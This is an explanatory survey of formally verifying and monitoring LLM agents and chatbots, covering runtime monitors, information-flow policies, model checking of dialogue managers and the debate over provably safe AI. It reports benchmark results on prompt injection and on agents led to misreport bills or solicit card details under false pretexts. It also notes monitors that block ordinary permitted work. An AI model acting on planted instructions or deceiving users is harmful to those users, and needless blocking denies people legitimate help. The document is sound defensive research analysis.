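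*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. One rule requires that before the agent opens an order, it has successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. An SMT solver tests whether the history plus the new call can still satisfy all the rules. If not, the program discards the call and has the model generate another. With models such as Claude, whose token probabilities are not public, the program has to request a whole new call. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier version of the retail tasks, the share of conversations that followed the rules rose from 93.0 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5 to 80.5 percent. The second measure counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule, so part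 of that gain may come from the scoring. For the open model Qwen3-32B, average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Blocking attacks by blocking everything

LeanGuard's results against attackers are more striking. On DTap, a benchmark of attempts to make agents do harm, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and that of attacks hidden in tool outputs from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. These drops are easy to misread on their own because success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

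The reason is that Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change any. Agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without it. In 992 of them, all medical, LeanGuard refused to register the patient, so the later steps had no patient to work on. Another 810 required an unauthorised change, such as a booking, a trade or an email. LeanGuard also refused some calls because it couldn't determine their effect or because data was missing, but such a refusal came first in only 103 tasks.

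In telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, success on harmless tasks stayed at 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. A chatbot that only looks things up could therefore get this protection with almost no loss of usefulness. But the experiment doesn't test whether formal rules can distinguish legitimate bookings from malicious ones, because the agents couldn't make any bookings. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that permitted ordinary changes would protect less.

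### Policies that no monitor can enforce exactly

A monitor cannot enforce some policies even if all its facts are correct and the agent cannot bypass it. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches one run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can undo it. For example, "send no message after reading a secret file" is a safety property, and a monitor needs only two states to enforce it, "has read the file" and "has not".

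"Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer could still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a one-day deadline would make it a safety property, but a monitor that can only refuse actions couldn't enforce the deadline.

The language of Kamath and colleagues allows rules about the future, such as one requiring an agent to close every file it opens. While the agent is running, its program can only make sure that the rule could still be satisfied. If the agent tries to finish with a file open, the run ends in an error state, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover it.

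Rules against leaking information fail for another reason. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only what the agent did write. Designers have to enforce a stricter rule that also blocks harmless emails. FORGE, for example, records which earlier events could have influenced each action, and one of its policies is:

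```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

A strict information-flow policy blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file could have influenced it, even if the email quotes neither. Palumbo and colleagues tested such a policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, using GPT-4o with a simple defence that repeats the user's request. Without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7 percent of harmless tasks and 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded. With the strict policy, it completed only 33.2 percent of harmless tasks, and 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. A policy that checked whether the user had asked for each action seems the better compromise, since the agent completed 62.5 percent of harmless tasks and 0.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

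### Harm in the reply itself

A monitor for tool calls has nothing to check when the harm is in what the chatbot says. In the DTap experiments, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, which had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The agents misreported bills, misstated company policy or asked customers for card details under a false pretext. Among customer-service and travel attacks that need only text, 30.2 percent succeeded with LeanGuard and 41.0 percent without it.

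Contract layers extend the check to text. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that wraps every call to a language model in a contract, an idea from software engineering. The contract specifies the data types of the input and output and the conditions each must meet. A condition can be any test that a programmer can write, such as whether the reply contains a fixed disclosure sentence. If the output fails, the layer sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction, up to a set number of times.

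Whether these checks provide a guarantee depends on what the system does when the corrections run out. LeanGuard refuses the action. The contract layer is designed to keep the system running, so it can return either a safe default or the model's original output, which has failed the check. If it returns the original output, the contract guarantees nothing about what the user reads, and developers can only measure how often the model meets it. Leoveanu-Condrei proposes estimating this rate by grouping the conditions, measuring each group's success rate and multiplying the rates as if the groups were independent. If the same bad replies tend to fail several groups at once, the product understates how often a reply passes them all. If the layer returns the safe default, the contract does guarantee a simple condition, such as including the disclosure sentence, provided that the default contains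 the sentence.

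## Dialogue systems with an explicit state and explicit knowledge

A contract tests one reply at a time, so a reply can pass every test and still come at the wrong point in the conversation. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, call this procedural hallucination. In one of their examples, a user asks to view a flat and the system says the viewing is booked before asking which flat. They built a benchmark of 36,278 dialogues, most of which contain such errors. To produce the errors, they had a language model follow a workflow up to a chosen turn, then instructed it to skip steps, repeat them or pursue another goal.

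Because the researchers planted the errors, the benchmark doesn't measure how often chatbots make them. The turns before the planted error give some indication, since human judges found that these turns followed the workflow in 95 percent of cases. In the other 5 percent, either the model departed from a workflow it had clear instructions to follow, or the judges were mistaken.

To rule out such errors, a program needs an explicit record of where the conversation stands and what the speakers have established.

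### Three meanings of grounding

Researchers often say that such a record "grounds" the conversation, but they use the word for three different things.

*Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding* (Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes a learner that has to work out which visible objects a teacher's words refer to. It updates its estimate each time the teacher speaks, and it learned from less data when it could reason about words such as "both" and "every". A proof can use that reasoning because the logic of "every" is exact, but it has to assume that "red block" refers to a particular object, since the learner only estimates that link.

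A dialogue system can also link its claims to recorded facts. The verifier in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) keeps a record of the claims made in a conversation and their current status. It accepts a new reply only if every claim supporting it still stands. Suppose a chatbot says that a refund is due because a flight was cancelled, and the customer then explains that the flight was only delayed. Once the record marks the claim about the cancellation as withdrawn, any reply that depends on that claim fails the check. A program can perform this check exactly, so a proof can use it. The proof still assumes that the record matches what the speakers said and that no attacker can alter the record.

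Grounding also refers to building shared understanding, as when a caller gives a date, the system repeats it and the caller says yes. A proof can use the logged events but not the understanding itself. Walton (2004), in *Model Checking Agent Dialogues*, describes the same limit for software agents: without access to an agent's internal state, others can verify whether its messages follow a protocol but not what it believes.

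### Checking a conversation for contradictions

*No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) proposes translating a whole conversation into logic and testing it for contradictions. The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and reports no experiments. A verification agent either questions the language model itself or observes its conversation with a person. This produces a list of moves. An "open" move names a topic, an "assert" move gives a conclusion and its support, and a "close" move ends a speaker's part. *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021) had defined dialogues between an "investigator" and a "suspect" in much the same way.

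The check combines three sets of formulas:

- $\Sigma_P$, the protocol, with the rules about which moves are allowed
- $\Sigma_D$, the dialogue, with one rule of the form "support gives conclusion" for each assertion
- $\Sigma_V$, the properties that the designers require

The conversation passes if no contradiction follows from the three together:

$$\Sigma_P \cup \Sigma_D \cup \Sigma_V \nvdash \bot$$

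In the paper's example, the language model generates the statement that $p$ implies $q$ and then the statement that $q$ implies $r$, but $\Sigma_V$ requires that $r$ must not follow from $p$. Together, the two statements imply that $r$ follows from $p$, so the check fails. For an airline, $p$ could be "the ticket has the cheapest fare", $q$ "the ticket is flexible" and $r$ "the ticket is refundable". Neither statement alone implies that the cheapest tickets are refundable, so checking each reply separately could miss the problem.

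The outcome depends on how the designers write the requirement. In ordinary logic, the two assertions don't contradict the natural-seeming requirement "If the ticket has the cheapest fare, it is not refundable", because all three rules are true if no ticket has the cheapest fare. A contradiction appears only when the dialogue also states that this customer has such a ticket. Without that fact, the verifier has to test directly whether "$p$ gives $r$" follows from the dialogue to get the failure that the paper describes. Nieves and colleagues leave the choice of logic open.

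A contradiction also doesn't show that the chatbot made a mistake. Nieves and colleagues note that the cause can be an illegal move, incompatible assertions, or a property that was violated or badly chosen. When the verification agent observes a conversation, the user's assertions go into $\Sigma_D$ as well. If a customer insists that a ticket is refundable and the chatbot correctly disagrees, the formulas contradict each other. There is also no move for withdrawing a claim, so a mistake stays in $\Sigma_D$ after the chatbot corrects it. Recording a status for each claim, as in *Grounded Continuation*, would help with both problems.

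Passing the check is also weak evidence that a chatbot's claims are true. A chatbot can repeat the same false claim throughout a conversation without contradicting itself, and the check detects the error only if $\Sigma_V$ contains the relevant facts.

The protocol rules are the easiest part to check because they concern only the type and order of moves. A program that checked them would find a fault in the paper's example, where only the verification agent makes a closing move, although the definition requires each participant to make one.

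### From free text to moves, and from one transcript to all

The formal part of the proposal takes assertions already divided into support and conclusion, but people and language models write sentences, which must first be translated. Nieves and colleagues list a reliable mapping from conversations to formal states as the first open challenge. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Even our cheapest tickets can usually be changed." The translator has to decide whether "can be changed" means "flexible" and how to represent "usually". If it leaves the rule out, the verifier misses a contradiction, and if it drops only "usually", the verifier may report a contradiction that doesn't exist. Amazon's service makes the same kind of translation error even with a fixed list of variables that people can vet in advance, which an open conversation doesn't have.

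The check also covers only one transcript, and the next reply could contradict it. Nieves and colleagues suggest examining all possible continuations, which requires rules about what can come next. A language model alone has no such rules and usually gives some probability to almost any next sentence, including a denial of what it has just said. Practically every unrestricted chatbot can therefore contradict itself in some continuation, and developers can only estimate how often this happens.

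A guarantee about a dialogue can hold if a program limits the possible moves. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) translates debates into systems with finitely many states and uses existing tools to check how the debates can develop. The method starts from a given set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others, so nobody can introduce a new argument during the debate.

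### Model checking a booking system

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds. It is well suited to a dialogue manager, the part of a chatbot that chooses the next step, if the manager has finitely many states. Suppose a telephone booking system sorts each message into a class and follows this table:

| State | Caller's message | System's reply | Next state |
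|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Gives a date | "Shall I book it?" | Confirm |
| Date | Asks if this is a machine | Fixed disclosure | Date |
| Date | Anything else | "Which date would you like?" | Date |
| Confirm | Yes | "It's booked." | Booked |
| Confirm | Anything else | "Shall I book it?" | Confirm |

The property is that the system never makes a booking while a question about its identity is unanswered. The checker adds a yes-or-no variable for an unanswered question, which gives at most six combinations with the three states. It starts in Date with no unanswered question and follows every possible message. It finds a counterexample in which the caller gives a date, asks "Are you a robot?", hears "Shall I book it?" again and says yes. Each row looks reasonable by itself, but the last one applies even when the identity question is unanswered.

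Adding a row that sends the disclosure in the Confirm state fixes the fault. The system can then reach only Date, Confirm and Booked, each with no question left unanswered. From any of these three combinations, every message leads to one of the same three, which proves the property for conversations of any length.

Model checkers can also check properties that a runtime monitor cannot enforce. The property "every conversation eventually ends" is false here, and the counterexample is a loop in which the caller keeps giving answers the system doesn't recognise. The property "a booking always remains possible until the system has made one" is true.

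The proof takes the class of each message as given, so it doesn't cover questions that the classifier mislabels. The size of the system is also a limit, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of combinations, and 30 variables allow more than a billion.

Walton keeps the number of states down by leaving each agent's reasoning out of the model. In the paper's example, a seller makes an offer, and the buyer can accept it, reject it or propose another price, which the seller can answer in the same ways. The protocol determines who may send which message and when, while a separate procedure, which can be arbitrarily complex, makes the decisions. Today, a language model could make them. A proof would then cover the order of the messages but not whether the agreed price is sensible.

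Walton translated such protocols for the model checker SPIN and reported a high success rate in detecting failures. These failures arise easily. In the protocol printed in the paper, the buyer stops if no offer arrives in time, but the seller starts waiting again after every timeout. If the offer arrives just after the buyer has stopped, the seller appears to wait forever.

*A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* (Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo, 2023) provides templates that help developers describe a conversation for the model checker Uppaal before they build the chatbot. A few developers evaluated the method and found it helpful for prototyping and refining requirements, but their judgments don't measure how many faults it finds. Gatti and colleagues suggest combining the method with their runtime monitors, since a check at the design stage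 could simplify the properties left to monitor. For spoken systems, *Formalising control in robust spoken dialogue systems* describes a similar approach based on Communicating Sequential Processes, a mathematical language for programs that exchange messages.

All these proofs are about a model of the dialogue, so they apply to the finished chatbot only if its program follows the same transitions. This is easiest to ensure if the program runs the same transition table that the developers checked.

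### Probabilities about a simulated patient

Some properties of a conversation are too uncertain for a yes-or-no answer. In *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) modelled therapy sessions with one automaton for the patient and one for the therapist. From transcripts of counselling sessions, they estimated how often each kind of utterance occurs in each phase and which phase follows, then added formulas for how the patient's mood changes. They used statistical model checking, which runs random simulations to estimate how often a property holds. The table compares three ways for the therapist to choose the next kind of utterance.

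| Requirement | Choice that most improves mood | Random choice | Frequencies from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist reaches sympathetic reasoning | 74–84% | 67–77% | 67–77% |
| Session ends with the patient in a good enough mood | 20–29% | 17–26% | 10–19% |
| Good enough mood lasts for a set time | 94–100% | 86–95% | 91–99% |

The strategy aimed at mood has the highest range in every row, but most of the ranges overlap, so its advantage is uncertain even within the model. More simulations would narrow the ranges but would not show how a real patient would respond, because the probabilities describe a simulated patient. The experiment also did not use a working chatbot. Dettori and colleagues plan to build, but have not yet built, the module that turns the chosen strategy into replies.

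### A salt adviser for heart-failure patients

*Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients* (Tayal, Salunke and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tells heart-failure patients, who have to limit their salt intake, how much salt a food contains. A neural network extracts the food, its type, the cooking method, the weight and the unit. An ordinary program asks for missing details, looks the food up in a US government database, scales the value to the portion and puts the result into a template. The program was necessary because a fine-tuned language model alone identified the details correctly but gave the right amount of salt only 2 percent of the time (Tayal and Di Eugenio, 2025, *Thesis Proposal*).

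The researchers compared this assistant with one based on GPT-4, which had access to the same database and was instructed to behave as similarly as possible. Twenty African American patients spoke with both assistants in their hospital rooms, in random order, and asked both about the same foods.

| | Rules and templates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an amount of salt | 84% | 62% |
| Gave the correct amount | 37% | 24% |
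| Portion weights identified correctly | 29 of 85 | 59 of 64 |
| Average words per reply | 14.5 | 54.5 |
| Patients who preferred it | 11 | 9 |

The comparison of correct amounts favours the rule-based assistant because the researchers took the first database entry that matched the description as the right answer, and this assistant chooses its answer in the same way. GPT-4 could pick an equally plausible entry and still be marked wrong.

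Even by this measure, the rule-based assistant was usually wrong, and it had particular trouble with portions. Patients spoke of "forkfuls" or compared a hot dog to a mobile phone, and GPT-4 handled such descriptions much better. When the rule-based assistant could not determine a weight, it assumed 100 grams. A patient who asked about 2 pounds of a food with 400 milligrams of salt per 100 grams could be told that it contained 400 milligrams, a fifth of the study's daily limit of 2,000 milligrams, instead of about 3,600.

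Tayal and colleagues did not prove anything about either assistant. A developer could prove that the program scales values correctly and that every reply gives the amount in milligrams. But the error analysis lists 27 missed details and only five wrong calculations, so a proof of the arithmetic would have prevented few of the errors.

A design that limits replies is useful even if it does not prove them right, as the GPT-4 assistant's behaviour shows. The assistant was told to use fewer than 40 words, ask one question at a time and never mention the database. It averaged 54.5 words, asked several questions in about 7 percent of its turns and mentioned the database in 38.5 percent of its utterances. Fixed templates can meet all three limits every time. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but developers would still have to measure how often.

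A log of questions and answers doesn't establish shared understanding. In one exchange, GPT-4 asked for the weight of a sausage in grams, and the patient answered "5 milligrams", then "100 milligrams" after an explanation. The 2026 version of *Conversational Assistants to Support Patients with Heart Failure* concludes that the two systems complement each other and recommends combining them.

### Routing questions about HIV

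Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGenChat*, describe such a combination for questions about HIV. A rule-based chatbot holds 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS. A language model with 8 billion parameters writes freer answers, with the most similar approved questions and answers in its prompt. Fixed rules choose between the two:

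1. If the question's risk score is above 0.8, the rule-based chatbot answers.
2. The rule-based chatbot also answers until it has handled at least 15 questions.
3. After that, the system considers the language model's draft only if a score based on its confidence, its past performance and the risk exceeds 0.5.
4. If a reference answer exists, the draft's similarity to it must exceed 0.6. Otherwise, the rule-based chatbot answers.

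The paper contains no proof, but one small guarantee follows from the first rule. If the program works as described, the language model never answers a question with a risk score above 0.8. Users who ask such a question get a reply that people wrote in advance, though it may not be the right one.

The score comes from a list of keywords, such as "die" for unacceptable risk and "medication" for high risk, but a question like "Can I stop taking my pills?" contains neither word. When there is no reference answer, which is when the check matters most, the system accepts the draft without the comparison in the last rule. Even with a reference answer, a draft with the opposite meaning might pass, because similarity between embeddings detects negation poorly, as the filtering of the robot questions suggested.

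Aydin and colleagues tested an automated harm classifier on the 47 UNAIDS entries but did not test the chatbot with users. The classifier classified 43 entries as harmless both with and without the answer. The other four are probably false alarms, since UNAIDS wrote the material for the public. The test evaluates a possible tool for assessing risk and doesn't measure the safety of the chatbot's replies.

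### Schema graphs for conversations about exercise

A schema graph describes the possible course of a conversation as a network of acts, such as "ask about symptoms", without fixing the wording. Tayal and Di Eugenio plan to use such graphs to advise heart-failure patients on exercise. They worked with healthcare professionals to draw 16 paths that begin with a question such as "Can I exercise with heart failure?" Patients often volunteer information that makes a later question unnecessary, so the researchers generated all subsequences of each path, which gave 1,078 dialogue states. One model would learn from these sequences to predict the next act, and a language model would put the act into words. Their paper is a thesis proposal and doesn't report a finished system or a user study.

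In the planned design, the graph serves as training data, so it guides the conversation but doesn't guarantee anything. A trained model can still predict an act that no path in the graph contains. To provide a guarantee, a program would have to reject every act that the graph doesn't permit at that point. The designers could then model-check the graph to prove, for example, that the system never recommends exercise before asking about symptoms.

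The expanded set of sequences would probably fail that check, because a subsequence can omit the question about symptoms even if the patient has never mentioned them. The state would have to record what the patient has already said. Even with a correct graph, the language model could add a recommendation to a sentence meant only to ask a question.

### Choosing what to control

Finite-state dialogues have long had a reputation for rigidity. *Automaton-Descriptions and Theorem-Proving* argues that they cannot cope with corrections and counter-questions. In the booking example, a caller who says "Actually, make it Friday" in the Confirm state hears "Shall I book it?" again. If the caller takes this as agreement and says yes, the system books the original date, even though it still has the property that the model checker proved. Designers can add a row for corrections, but they have to foresee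 each kind of digression.

A language model that only interprets the user's messages can reduce this rigidity without affecting the proof. It could recognise "make it Friday" as a change of date, while the table still determines the next step. A misinterpretation could lead to a wrong booking, but not to a transition that the table forbids. If the model also writes the replies, the proof no longer covers what the user reads. It therefore makes sense to use fixed wording for disclosures, prices and doses, and to let the model write only where a bad sentence would do little harm.

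The loss of naturalness may be acceptable. In the heart-failure study, 11 of the 20 patients preferred the assistant with templates, although with so few patients the true share could be between about 32 and 77 percent.

Limited coverage is the more serious drawback. An explicit state can represent only subjects that the designers anticipated. For anything else, the system has to refuse, pass the user to a person or let a language model answer without the guarantee. Developers who prove something about a dialogue manager could also report how much of real users' conversations stays within the states they checked. If users leave those states in half of their conversations, the proof covers at most part of that half.

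## What a proof about a network leaves unproved

A model checker can cover every state of a dialogue manager, but its result is still about a formula, and developers usually want to conclude something about people. Take a chatbot that must not give harmful medical advice. Suppose it states doses only in a fixed template, and its developers prove that the template never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, the usual limit for an adult. To conclude that the chatbot's advice is safe, they need five more premises:

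1. The formula expresses what the developers meant.
2. The inputs in the proof cover real use.
3. The program that answers users is the one the developers verified.
4. The parts of the system work together as the proof assumes.
5. The reply has the assumed effect on the person who reads it.

### Testing the premises on medical advice

The dose limit captures only a small part of what "harmful" means. Four grams can be too much for someone with liver disease, and the formula has no variable for that. The limit also doesn't cover other advice, so a chatbot could satisfy it while telling a patient with a heart attack to rest at home. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) concludes that formalising the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the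 conversation. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A measurable stand-in such as the dose limit avoids both problems, but a system that optimises strongly for a stand-in tends to find the cases where it no longer matches what people wanted.

Covering real use is less of a problem in this example, because the program that fills in the template can enforce the limit whatever the user writes. Proofs about a sentence classifier cover far less of real use because of the embedding gap. Guarantees based on tests also weaken when people change their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has completed a million miles safely. Other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

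Users cannot directly confirm that the running program is the verified one. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that someone who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether it describes the chatbot they are using. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that users must then trust the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Rounding can also make the running network differ from the verified one. If a company updates its language model every week, it needs a new proof every week, whereas a proof about a template program remains valid as long as the program is unchanged.

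The way parts combine can matter more than how good each part is. For example, a second filter adds nothing if it misses the same dangerous replies as the first. Separate systems can also cause harm together. Someone who asks one chatbot about back pain and another about a cold could be advised by each to take 3 grams of paracetamol a day. Each dose is within the daily limit, but a person who follows both answers takes 6 grams, which exceeds it. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that systems which each behave as intended can still be harmful in combination.

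The premise about a reply's effect on the reader is the hardest to support. One patient in the heart-failure study gave the weight of a sausage as 5 milligrams, so developers can't assume that readers handle units correctly. Dickson adds that no one modeling a reply's effects can know in advance what the recipient will do with it, or even whose mind to model, since the recipient may pass it on to anyone.

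### The case for aiming at guarantees

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful hardware run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python.

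They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside to verify. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would extract what it had learned as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which a tool turned a network that adds numbers into Python, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly. Medical knowledge would be far harder to handle this way, partly because no short specification defines what the extracted program should compute.

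Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that nothing weaker than proof is enough on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct in principle for a computer with finitely many states, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But the shortest proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw. The inference is weaker still for the world outside the computer, where the absence of any proof shows only that some world consistent with the axioms violates the property. Axioms about medicine and human behaviour would leave out so much that this world need not be ours.

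Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or a bound that the system meets the specification according to the model. An invented drug shows how they fit together:

- World model: half of the drug in a patient's body disappears between doses.
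- Specification: the amount in the body never exceeds 4 units.
- Verifier: it proves that a system which never recommends more than 2 units per dose meets the specification.

The proof takes one line. If the amount after a dose is at most 4, at most 2 remains when the next dose is due, and adding at most 2 brings the total to at most 4 again. The amount starts at zero, so it stays within the limit after any number of doses. Without the world model, the verifier could prove only that the system never recommends more than 2 units, which doesn't show that this amount is safe.

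The proof applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. If 30 percent of the drug disappears between doses instead of half, the amount can approach 6.7 units. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to account for this uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, so the guarantee weakens with every step, as per-turn guarantees for conversations do. If that chance is at most 0.1 percent, a property proved for 1,000 steps is only guaranteed to hold in reality with a probability of at least 37 percent, even if the proof is correct.

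They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none to formally verified abstractions of physics, and verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. One application they list is a medical diagnosis agent, whose world model would be "a model of the human body" and environmental factors. This is more a goal than a design, since the paper contains no such model.

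They attempt this despite the difficulty because they think tests alone cannot support high confidence in systems that could do great damage. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but engineers also relied on safety margins and inspections to reach that rate, and they did not prove that any bridge would stand.

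### Objections and replies

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter involve the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that the Perseverance rover's lander software would not fail because of its own bugs. But software accounts for only about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, according to an analysis Dickson cites, and the proof did not cover the rest. Predicting whether a virus will harm people would be much harder. A leading simulation in 2022 simulated 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

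Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model need not be exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly more. In the drug example, the model could allow for a loss of between 30 and 50 percent between doses. The largest dose that provably keeps the amount within 4 units is then 1.2, because 0.7 × 4 + 1.2 = 4. This dose keeps the amount within the limit for patients throughout the range, although those who clear the drug quickly may get too little. Ammann's own example is a screen that rejects any virus whose proteins might let it enter a human cell. It doesn't require simulating a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

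This works when there is a safe default, but medical advice often has none. A chatbot that refuses every medical question never recommends a dangerous dose, but it also fails to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

People are also difficult to overapproximate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the specification would have to hold for all of them. If the set includes everything a person might do, no reply can be proved safe, because a reader can misread or ignore any advice. If it includes only following instructions exactly, the proof doesn't apply to many real patients. Researchers could choose a set in between by studying how patients act on advice, but the guarantee would then depend on those studies. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of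 human psychology.

Ammann largely concedes the point for chatbots and does not consider the approach promising for building safe ones, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far formal methods can extend into the physical world and how much of the danger from AI they would remove. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but argues that they cannot replace other work on AI safety, partly because narrow verified tools would not compete well with generally capable AI.

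Both proposals for world models also include a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Because the guarantee depends on the model being right, the monitor is still useful for testing the model, despite another commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make it pointless. For example, a blood test that finds 5 units of the drug shows that either the model is wrong about this patient or the patient took more than the recommended dose.

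### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of safety, and they often cite Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never tells a user to double the dose", rather than properties of its text, such as its length. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

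The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Any program $p$ can be turned into a chatbot that responds to every message by running $p$ and, once $p$ stops, replying "Double the dose." If $p$ never stops, the chatbot never gives this dangerous advice. If $p$ stops, every user gets that advice. A verifier that was correct about every such chatbot would therefore determine, for every program, whether it stops, which is impossible.

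This rules out a single verifier that is sound, always finishes and never returns "unknown", for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a chatbot that answers every message with "Please ask your doctor" provably never tells anyone to double a dose. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro responds to the objection that engineers need not verify software in general, because they can design systems so that verification is possible. If they cannot prove that a design is safe, they can choose another one.

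Melo, Máximo and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). No test works for arbitrary AI systems, but developers can start from parts with a proved property and combine them by operations that preserve it, which gives an unlimited supply of provable systems. One construction Melo and colleagues describe is a runtime monitor, which replaces any output that a "judge" program rejects with an approved default. They say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge, so developers still have to solve the problem of writing the specification.

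They also show that a small design choice can put a system beyond such a guarantee. A language model with a token limit always stops, but an agent program that keeps calling the model until it reports that the task is finished might never stop. A judge that waits for the final result might then never receive one. Limiting the number of calls prevents this.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) takes a much more pessimistic view in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper accepts that a verifier can certify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. It concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

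A rule could avoid much of this problem by letting a system install a new version only with a proof that the version still has the property. It would also block safe changes for which nobody finds a proof, and the paper counts this kind of restriction as a loss of generality. The loss seems acceptable for a medical chatbot. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could audit a general AI, and that the auditor would then need its own auditor. That may be true if the auditor has to work out whether a system is safe, but a program that only checks a supplied proof can be very simple.

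Großmann also lists a worst-case result by Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out an efficient filter that works for every model, but a developer could still have a good filter for a particular model.

### The UK programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems behind a "gatekeeper", a program that lets the AI act only within mathematically verified limits. The plan was also to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

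In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The current plan, which Ammann set out as programme director in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million reserved for specialised AI to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

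The first applications are in cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. An earlier American programme, HACMS, provided good evidence that such software can work. It put verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. The UK programme, which ends in 2027, lists medical-device controllers and clinical trial planning among its possible applications, but not chatbots.

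### Cheaper proofs and the specifications that remain

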